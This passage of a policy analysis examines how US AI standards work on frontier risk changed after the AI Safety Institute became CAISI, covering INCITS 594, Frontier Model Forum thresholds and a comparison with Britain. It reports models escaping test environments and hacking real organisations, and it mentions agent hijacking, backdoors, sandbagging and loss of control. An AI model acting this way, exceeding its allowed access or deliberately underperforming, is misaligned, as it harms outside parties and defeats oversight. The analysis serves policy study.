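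CyberScoop links the effort to guides for an international audience from the previous May and December. Those guides are not standards, and Seymour did not name a standards body. "AI cybersecurity" can mean protecting AI systems or using AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and Seymour talked about both. If the administration meant protecting AI systems, ISO/IEC was already close to finishing a standard for that, 27090, with NIST's help. Promoting it would probably be less work for American diplomats, but they would have to share the credit because it is an international standard.

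The concerns NIST described in June 2026 support the same conclusion. Evans and Leaman listed Chinese investment and influence in standards bodies, European standards that might disadvantage American companies, and the difficulty of keeping pace with technology. These concerns apply to quantum computing and biotechnology as much as to AI, and none of them is about what a powerful model might do.

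### From American tests to international texts

The US government has done far more on frontier risks at home than it has visibly done in ISO/IEC. The last column below rates the evidence that Americans promote work on each risk in international standards, not whether they take the risk seriously.

| Risk | US activity under Biden | US activity since January 2025 | International venue | Evidence of American promotion there |
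|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks with AI | Subject of the TRAINS task force; draft guidance on misuse | Six evaluations of Chinese models; joint tests with Britain | 25568, whose 2024 outline covers malware and hacking | Weak: NIST contributes, but China proposed the project |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Subject of TRAINS; draft guidance on misuse | One biological evaluation; draft on uplift; consortium task group | 25568, whose 2024 outline covers access to weapons knowledge | Weak, for the same reason |
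| Agent hijacking | Early tests on an Anthropic model | Two evaluations; hacking competition; agent initiative; draft taxonomy | 25568, which covers hidden instructions; possibly 42119-7 | Moderate: NIST wants standards on agent security, but no submission is known |
| Backdoors | No separate goal for the AI Safety Institute | Instructions to look for them in adversaries' systems; no published evaluation | 27090, through its advice on data poisoning | Moderate: NIST contributed, but the project began in 2022 |
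| Loss of control | "System autonomy" among the subjects for testing; absent from guidance on misuse | Voluntary practices for control incidents | 25568, whose 2024 outline covers "uncontrollable model autonomy"; 25870 for incidents that cause or could cause harm | Very weak: the clearest text came from a Chinese-led project, and no American submission is known |

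## Is the United States preparing a standard on frontier risk?

In June 2026 ANSI invited companies, government agencies, academics and civil society groups to help write an American standard called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The project belongs to INCITS, whose AI committee also prepares the US positions for SC 42. It is the clearest American attempt so far to write a formal standard on frontier risk, and it began about a year after the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute.

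### Project INCITS 594

According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the standard will cover the whole process of managing risk from the most advanced general-purpose systems. ANSI gives "advanced cybersecurity or biological threats" as examples. The word "unique" in the standard's title suggests that the drafters are interested in risks that frontier AI adds, rather than those it shares with older software, so biased hiring tools would probably fall outside the standard.

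ANSI does not say who proposed the project. The most likely candidate is the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association that spoke at NIST's incident workshop in May. ANSI's announcement quotes only Rohit Israni, who chairs INCITS/AI, and Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director. Twelve days earlier, in *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) had told a House subcommittee about "ongoing efforts to standardize frontier AI frameworks" and cited the INCITS project in a footnote. These are documents in which developers explain how they will handle the most extreme risks from their models, so Meserole seems to see the project as a way to turn the companies' own documents into a common standard. The Forum's involvement does not prove that it proposed the project.

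There is no public list of participants either. In INCITS's April 2024 membership list, only two of the Forum's six members, Amazon and Microsoft, were on the AI committee, although Google has also supplied the committee's vice-chair. Developers may have become more active since then. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the bodies the company takes part in.

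The "202x" in the project's full number, INCITS 594-202x, is a placeholder for the year of publication. Meserole dates the project's web page to 14 May 2026 in a footnote. ANSI was still looking for contributors in mid-June, and no draft has become public since.

### How it could reach SC 42

ANSI's announcement does not mention SC 42, and there is no public record that the United States has offered the project there. It could do so in four steps:

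1. INCITS/AI, acting as the US advisory group, decides to offer the text.
2. ANSI submits it to SC 42 as a proposal for a new project, with the American draft attached.
3. The participating countries approve the project by a two-thirds majority.
4. A working group takes over the draft and changes it as its members see fit.

The first step would be fairly easy, because the same committee writes the American standard and would recommend it. NIST plans to use much the same route for its Zero Drafts.

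The vote would be harder because SC 42 already has the Chinese-led project on generative AI, whose 2024 outline covered similar dangers. Other countries could reasonably ask why they need a second document, and the Americans would have to show that frontier models need separate treatment. Even if SC 42 accepted a proposal in early 2027, the normal 36-month limit would allow the work to continue until 2030.

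### The Forum's risk categories

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. The Forum's stated mission includes supporting the development of standards. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) surveys its members' frameworks.

The Forum concluded that a risk belongs in a framework if a model makes the harm easier than existing tools do, the harm could be severe and widespread, and there is a credible way for it to happen. It should also be a harm that could happen very quickly or be impossible to undo. Developers were converging on three groups of risks that fit this description:

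- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
- advanced cyber threats;
- "advanced autonomous behavior threats".

The third group covers loss of control. It includes systems that act against human intentions, perhaps in pursuit of aims that emerged during training, and systems that rapidly improve themselves. But the Forum's claim of agreement means only that every member's framework includes risks from at least two of the groups, so a member could leave out autonomous behaviour.

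### Two thresholds and a disputed baseline

Developers usually apply two thresholds in turn. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". If a model crosses this threshold, the company has to examine it more closely and may have to add protections, but the model may still be safe enough to release. The second, an "acceptable training or deployment threshold", applies to the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is too high, the company holds the model back or pauses its development.

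This arrangement lets a company prepare for an ability that no model has yet. CAISI's focus on "demonstrable risks" may make that harder.

The companies disagree about whether to measure a new model's risk against what was available on a fixed date, such as 2023, or against what is available when they release it. In an invented example, an amateur has a 1% chance of completing a dangerous task in 2023, and each of five successive models adds two percentage points. A company restricts any model that adds more than five points.

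| Model | Amateur's chance of success | Increase since 2023 | Increase over the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 5% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Third | 7% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Fourth | 9% | 8 points | 2 points |
| Fifth | 11% | 10 points | 2 points |

The third model crosses the threshold if risk is measured from 2023, but no model crosses it if each is compared only with its predecessor, even though the amateur's chance has risen elevenfold by the end. The Forum calls this problem "risk creep". A fixed date also has a drawback, because a careful company might hold back a model while a competitor releases an equally capable one, and the public would be no safer.

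In mid-2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessments, before taking safeguards into account. OpenAI could adjust its safeguards if another company had released a similar system without comparable protections. It had to confirm that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. A common standard would have to adopt one of these approaches or allow both.

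### The request to NIST

Three months after that survey, the Frontier Model Forum tried to bring frontier risk into NIST's draft standard on testing, which NIST meant to be a general framework for designing tests of many different systems. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard*, dated 12 September 2025, the Forum asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI.

The Forum argued that nobody can fully specify in advance what a general-purpose model can do. A system that looks for pneumonia on X-rays has one kind of input and a narrow range of outputs, so testers know roughly what could go wrong, but a general-purpose model may have abilities in biology or hacking that its testers never thought to check. The Forum therefore wanted the appendix to cover methods such as threat modelling, in which experts work out how an attacker might use a model to cause a particular harm.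 It also wanted the guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards and suggested contributing it to SC 42.

NIST has not published a full draft, so it is not yet known whether it will accept this request. The INCITS project could produce a separate standard containing much of what the Forum wanted, without NIST having to agree to an appendix.

The letter also asked NIST to explain how to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with existing alternatives. It did not mention risk creep, though it linked to the Forum's June report, which described risk creep as a drawback of that approach. A standard that adopted only the letter's advice would favour developers who want to compare each model with the latest ones on the market.

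### Loss of control drops out

In June 2025, the Forum's list of risks was broader than CAISI's. The Forum's later documents, which were closer to standards work, no longer differed from CAISI's on loss of control.

| Risk | Forum's survey, June 2025 | CAISI's examples of "demonstrable risks" | Forum's letter to NIST, September 2025 | ANSI's announcement, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named |
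| Biological threats | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Chemical threats | Named | Named | Named | Not named |
| Radiological and nuclear threats | Named | Not named, though the AI Action Plan adds them | Named | Not named |
| Loss of control | Named, as autonomous behaviour | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The drafters may still intend to cover loss of control, since the announcement's examples are not a complete scope and Israni refers in it to "increasingly autonomous and capable systems". They also have a legitimate technical reason to leave it until later: the Forum's survey describes autonomous behaviour as entirely novel and without established methods of assessment, and tests already in use are easier to standardise.

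The Frontier Model Forum has published much more on weapons than on catching models that misbehave on their own. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* listed 18 issue briefs. Six have titles about biological or other unconventional weapons. Only one, "Chain of Thought Monitorability", clearly concerns a method for catching such misbehavior, by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

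The drafters can now borrow the definition of a "control incident" that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026. NIST, the NSA and CISA's parent department were all members of INCITS/AI in 2024. If they still are, their staff could propose the definition themselves.

### The Denver session

ANSI devoted a session of its July summit in Denver to the project's subject. Meserole was to moderate a discussion among experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), in its summary of that day's AI talks, presents frontier risk as an extension of familiar work, with new questions that could mostly fit into the systems organisations already use to manage risk.

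The speakers considered how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for "empirical data that does not yet exist". Committees that accept this approach can start work on a danger before anyone has recorded an accident. Nothing in ANSI's summary is specifically about loss of control, although panellists discussing AI agents wanted the agents to "fail safely".

Speakers also discussed how to keep a standard from going out of date quickly. One answer is to keep it abstract. A clause that requires developers to set a threshold for biological risk could last for many years, while one that specifies a test and a score might be obsolete by the time countries vote on it. But the abstract clause lets each developer choose the score. The panels also discussed how to certify a system that changes after its assessment, as most frontier models do.

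### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI has asked for standards on recursive self-improvement (RSI), a subject much closer to loss of control. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, proposes complementary national and international standards, common measurements and shared methods of reporting incidents, all under American leadership. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) reports that the company wanted Washington to use CAISI and work with other countries on standards for frontier AI, "including for RSI".

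In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, describes fully autonomous recursive self-improvement (RSI) as AI systems independently driving the development of ever more capable successors. Lehane wrote that this was not happening yet but that AI was already speeding up parts of the research. The danger for human control is that each generation could arrive before people have finished checking the last. Lehane wanted standards for when development should slow or stop, and also asked for monitoring of misaligned behaviour. Neither subject appears in CAISI's list of functions.

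The timing was partly diplomatic. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* that American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in New York the day before, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was due to brief the UN Security Council within days. In July, Altman had proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and give access to AI to the countries and companies that followed them (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Such a forum would be closer to a club of governments than to ISO, where no country can withhold a technology from members that ignore a standard.

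### Are developers writing their own rules?

Industry may be carrying frontier risk into formal standards, whatever the government calls it. The companies began publishing their frameworks in late 2023, under Biden, and two of the main dangers in them reappear in an American standards project under Trump. The Forum asked NIST to take frontier testing to SC 42 when the White House had not instructed its delegations to do so. Lehane promised to work on industry standards "with or without government support".

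However, ANSI names only two dangers, and the administration accepts both. A committee that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington would have picked the same two, so the project is not yet evidence that industry would defend a subject the government neglects. OpenAI's statements are better evidence, because the company raised self-improvement and misalignment in its own name. But it did so in blog posts, and there is no sign yet of a corresponding text in a standards committee.

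A more suspicious reading is that developers are writing the rule by which others will judge them. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counted three states that had passed laws on frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new legislation increasingly uses companies' frameworks to hold them to account. If a law requires a framework and a recognised standard describes a good one, a company that follows the standard can cite it in its defence.

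Developers are also involved in other parts of the system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn standards into practical criteria for assessors. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law would adopt several state safety laws nationally and then override the states' own rules, as the Institute for Security and Technology explained. These plans could give the same few companies influence over the standard, how assessors apply it and the body that enforces it.

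The developers' best reply is that they already make the rules alone. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and says industry standards should complement mandatory federal safeguards and democratic oversight. In INCITS/AI, developers would instead have to reach consensus with the other members, which in 2024 included federal agencies and a charity. Developers also know more than anyone else about how their models behave, so a standard written without them would probably be worse.

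This reply is persuasive about the committee's rules but less so about who will write the standard. A large developer can pay someone to attend every meeting and prepare text between them, while a small charity may be able to attend only some. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, but it can influence a standard without lobbying by supplying the first draft.

Both readings can be true, and the wording on thresholds will matter more than the companies' motives. If the standard only has each developer choose a threshold and a baseline, formal standards will cover frontier risk, but the companies will still decide how much risk the public should bear. The Forum concluded in its own survey that this decision needs public debate and a wide range of participants. Sending the text to SC 42 would widen that range considerably, because foreign experts could rewrite the text and American developers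 would have no veto.

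## Did the change of language change the topics?

Project INCITS 594 deals with hacking and biological threats, which fit the administration's security language. But developers began publishing frameworks on such dangers in 2023, so the project might have started under the old language too. It is similarly hard to tell whether the new language changed the topics in much of the American record since 2025. While the government was changing its vocabulary, AI models became far better at hacking, Chinese developers became serious rivals, and American companies asked Washington for a different kind of help. Any of these could have changed the topics on its own.

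### Three views of the renaming

People who argued about the institute's new name in June 2025 had little to go on except Lutnick's statement. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He pointed out that the centre would still evaluate models and look for security flaws, in American systems as well as foreign ones. Whitford (2025), in *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role*, also expected little change in the work, and attributed the new name to Republicans' aversion to the word "safety", which they equate with burdensome regulation.

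Both were forecasts made within days of the announcement. Carson also wanted Congress to give the centre more resources and authority, and so had good reason to stress continuity.

Paulo Carvão, a Harvard fellow and former IBM executive, started close to this view and moved away from it. The day after the announcement, he thought the centre had kept some of the institute's core objectives but wondered whether security would be enough (*From safety to secure innovation*). A month later, *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) called the renaming a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". It argued that security is measurable but potentially narrow, while safety implies a commitment to reduce harm in general, including long-term and catastrophic harm. An office that gives up this broader commitment has less reason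 to study dangers it cannot yet measure.

Carvão and colleagues also analysed 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies favoured faster development with fewer rules. These figures suggest whom the administration was listening to, but they are not evidence of whether CAISI dropped any tests.

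A third view is that security language protected work on frontier risks that the word "safety" would have exposed to cuts. This is plausible, but it is hard to find anyone who argues it outright. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security*, published after Britain renamed its own institute, comes closest. It said it would be "fine" for Americans to copy the British name as long as the institute kept working to prevent both misuse and technical failures, which treats the name as a harmless concession rather than as protection. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* used a similar tactic when it argued for a permanent AI Safety Institute amid worry about the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

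The institute was under real threat in February 2025, when Fortune relayed reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. But it survived the spring under its old name. On 29 May, five days before Lutnick's announcement, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials planned to keep "Safety" in the title. An early draft of the press release gave the office largely the same responsibilities. Someone evidently disliked the word enough to remove it at the last moment, but officials who had planned to keep it can hardly have thought that it would get the office closed.

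The new name also did not guarantee the centre much influence. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that the centre had no role in a major AI order in June 2026 and that the Commerce Department declined to explain why.

ARI and Carvão can both be right because they were thinking about different parts of the work. Tests of hacking, biological misuse and agent hijacking continued, as ARI's Carson expected. Security language may have helped protect these subjects, but they were already easy to defend. "System autonomy", the item closest to loss of control, disappeared from the list of testing subjects, which is the sort of loss Carvão feared.

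*Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvão, 2026) described the administration in May 2026 as "rebuilding a version of early model testing under national security pressure". "Rebuilding" is too strong, because the White House had become interested in work that its own agency, CAISI, had never stopped doing. CAISI said that month that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet released. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026) noted that the centre had kept testing even though observers had expected it to turn from safety to acceleration.

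### What the rival explanations predict

If the new language changed the topics, they should shift after early 2025 towards dangers that involve an attacker. Under the other explanations, different topics would appear, or the same ones would appear at different times.

| Explanation | Topics that should gain | When |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Attackers and foreign adversaries, at the expense of failures without an attacker | From early 2025 |
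| More capable models | Hacking, and agents that exceed their limits | Soon after a new ability or an incident |
| Company interests | Risks that developers already manage; rules they can live with | After companies ask |
| Competition with China | Chinese models; influence in standards bodies | From DeepSeek's success in early 2025 |
| Congress | Whatever a law or budget specifies | After a vote |
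| Slow committees | None in ISO/IEC, whatever happens in Washington | Not for several years |

### Hacking and escaped agents

The American policy changes with the clearest timing followed changes in the models. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave a small number of companies access to Mythos, a model that was unusually good at exploiting software flaws. By early May, the administration was discussing government reviews of new models before release, an idea its officials had mocked under Biden. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to Mythos alone. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, as wanting companies to release models only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug".

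Hassett was talking about hacking, but he used the old word, "safety". When responding to an actual model, at least one senior official did not much mind which word he used, which makes it less likely that the change of vocabulary shaped the policy.

The guidance on control incidents fits this explanation even better. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in mid-July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing them for safety. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped from test environments that summer and hacked real organisations or websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar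 escapes were possible.

NIST, NSA and CISA published their practices in October, three months after the Hugging Face breach and twenty months after Vance's speech in Paris. The longer delay is hard to explain if the speech prompted them. Their contents also suggest a response to the summer's events. The agencies advise companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, and to block any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights. They say new advice is needed mainly because of the "agentic nature and advanced cyber capabilities" of the latest systems.

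Incidents only partly explain the guidance. The government was partly prepared when the escapes began, because NIST had held its incident workshop in May. That work stemmed partly from the Action Plan's instruction on incident response, which the White House had listed under security.

Security language may also have affected which incidents the government took up. An agent that breaks into another company's network is a problem for the NSA and CISA, whatever they think about loss of control. The agencies might not have acted if a model had secretly sabotaged its own developer's research and harmed nobody outside the company. This is a guess, but it would help explain why the guidance fits break-ins and payments nobody requested better than deliberately poor work.

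### Companies, China and Congress

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to turn the AI Safety Institute into a single "front door" to the government for AI companies, as Carvão and colleagues point out. Three months later, Lutnick made CAISI industry's main point of contact. According to FedScoop, the institute had already been industry's primary contact, so the change was smaller than it looks. The timing still fits an explanation based on company interests, but a single point of contact has no particular connection with hacking, biology or loss of control.

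Company interests explain INCITS 594 better, since developers already manage the two risks it names. But those interests don't explain why the government gave so little attention to loss of control in 2025, even though the Frontier Model Forum's survey of its members' frameworks had included that risk.

Competition with China explains which models CAISI writes about. All six of its published evaluations are of Chinese models, and the first came eight months after DeepSeek's success alarmed American investors. Competition explains the choice of risks less well. A government that wanted only to advertise American superiority could have compared the models on mathematics and software engineering without discussing weapons. The effect of competition is also hard to separate from that of the new language, because Lutnick and the White House introduced both in the same documents. The October guidance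 is the clearest exception to the competition explanation, because American agencies had little to gain against China by drawing attention to failures in American laboratories.

Congress might have removed "safety" from the institute's name even without Trump. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that some lawmakers had already backed bipartisan legislation to rename it, and that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned to reintroduce a bill calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. "Reliability" would have covered failures without an attacker more naturally than "security" does.

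This makes the name weaker evidence of a decision by the administration alone, but Congress has had little effect on the topics. No law yet specifies which topics the centre must work on. According to Goldman, Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand CAISI, the same ceiling as in the 2024 bill that funded the original institute. Lawmakers were evidently not funding a large new programme on any risk.

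### Committees that have barely had time to react

The slow pace of ISO/IEC work fits its record, perhaps too easily. The standard on AI security and the guidance on generative AI both suit the new language, but both projects began before 2025.

The continuity doesn't show that the new language had no effect, because a project that SC 42 approved in the week of Vance's speech would have until February 2028 to reach the approval stage. American experts may already have changed what they ask for in comments on existing drafts, but outsiders can't read those comments. New American proposals would be a better test, because the proposer chooses the subject. The only known candidate on frontier risk is INCITS 594, but ANSI announced it a month after the White House turned towards pre-release reviews, and with the developers' own association involved. At least two of the rival explanations therefore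 fit its timing just as well as the new language does.

### The same word in Britain

Britain is the most useful comparison, because its government replaced "safety" with "security" in its AI institute's name four months before the Americans renamed theirs. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". But the same announcement said that a new team would study criminal misuse, including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

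Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" that the UK government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Tech Brew (2025) cited Politico's finding that several wording changes on the AI Security Institute's website matched themes in Vance's speech. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) instead attributed the change to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

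Both the British and American governments shifted their focus away from bias and towards weapons, hacking and crime or foreign threats. But Kyle also continued to include loss of control among the risks. In *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that dangers might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the government could not ignore such risks. Lutnick's statement contains no similar warning about American models.

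In May 2025 the British institute, UK AISI, published a research agenda that listed autonomous systems among the most serious emerging risks, alongside cyber, chemical and biological threats and criminal misuse. Alignment and control was one of the agenda's three main areas, as the trade association techUK (2025) noted. *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, posted the next day, describes its subject as AI systems that are not under human control and pursue a course of action that could cause egregious harm. It adds that no known technical safeguard would remain reliable beyond artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

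In December 2025 UK AISI published a study of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. The researchers compared ten detection methods in an auditing game, an exercise in which investigators look for behaviour that others have hidden in a model. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, followed in May 2026 and drew on 25 interviews with experts from AI developers, governments, non-profits and universities. It assessed how easily people can audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards, and how that might change as models improve.

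In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the institute was studying both the abilities a model would need to evade human control and models' tendency to take misaligned actions. The institute also funds outside research on the subject through the Alignment Project, a group of funders that will distribute up to £27 million. That is more than twice CAISI's budget for 2026, though it comes from several funders and may be spread over more than one year.

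British security officials have also taken up the topic. In an October 2025 speech quoted by the House of Lords Library, the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, said that organisations like MI5 should already be considering autonomous AI that might one day escape human control. In Washington, the defence and security think tank CNAS (2026) similarly treats misalignment as a problem for the military and intelligence agencies, and compares it with earlier failures of automated weapons. Patriot missile batteries, for example, have failed without being hacked. In 1991 a timing error stopped one from intercepting an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers, and in 2003 Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft.

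The word "security" doesn't rule out work on loss of control, because British researchers do that work under that label and Americans could justify it in the same way. If American guidance neglected the subject, Lutnick's instructions and CAISI's resources probably explain this more than its name does. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. CAISI had about $15 million for the year, some of it a loan.

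Two countries are too few to prove this. The British may use "security" more loosely, and their AI Security Institute still describes itself in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as dedicated to "AI safety and security research". CAISI could also be doing unpublished work on loss of control. *Position* (2026), a paper on testing AI, attributes the two renamings to independent causes but describes a common move away from checking for catastrophic risk before release as the dominant public theme. That description fits the British institute's later publications poorly, though it may well fit the speeches and titles.

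### Staff time, credibility and leadership

A change of language can affect an office without changing its list of topics. For example, it might shift staff time from one subject to another or make other people trust the staff less. There is little evidence on these effects, and much of it concerns White House politics rather than vocabulary.

CAISI publishes no breakdown of its staff's time. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led alignment research at OpenAI, so it has the expertise to study loss of control. But its small staff also has to compare Chinese models with American ones, answer companies and watch foreign regulation, which leaves less time for that work. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of White House hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. The quarrel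 with Anthropic may have disrupted the centre's work more than the change of name did.

There are some signs that CAISI has a credibility problem. In documents about their 2026 models, OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found less, or it may have reported its findings privately. Carvão notes that CAISI's earlier work with both companies uncovered vulnerabilities that they later fixed. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. If so, the ban was short or did not cover Chinese models, because CAISI published two assessments of them in July. Foreign experts who knew of the ban would still have reason to wonder which results they were not seeing, whatever CAISI called its work.

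There is no direct evidence that allied governments trust CAISI less because of its language. Britain tested Kimi K3 with CAISI in July 2026, more than a year after the renaming. But UK AISI has also been building other partnerships. In May 2026 it agreed with Australia's AI Safety Institute to share research and work on good practice in evaluation, and in June it published a joint statement with Germany on developing advanced AI safely. Britain might have made both agreements even without the American change of language, but they give it more partners for future proposals. It also now has more published research on monitoring and sandbagging to offer a standards committee than the United States does.
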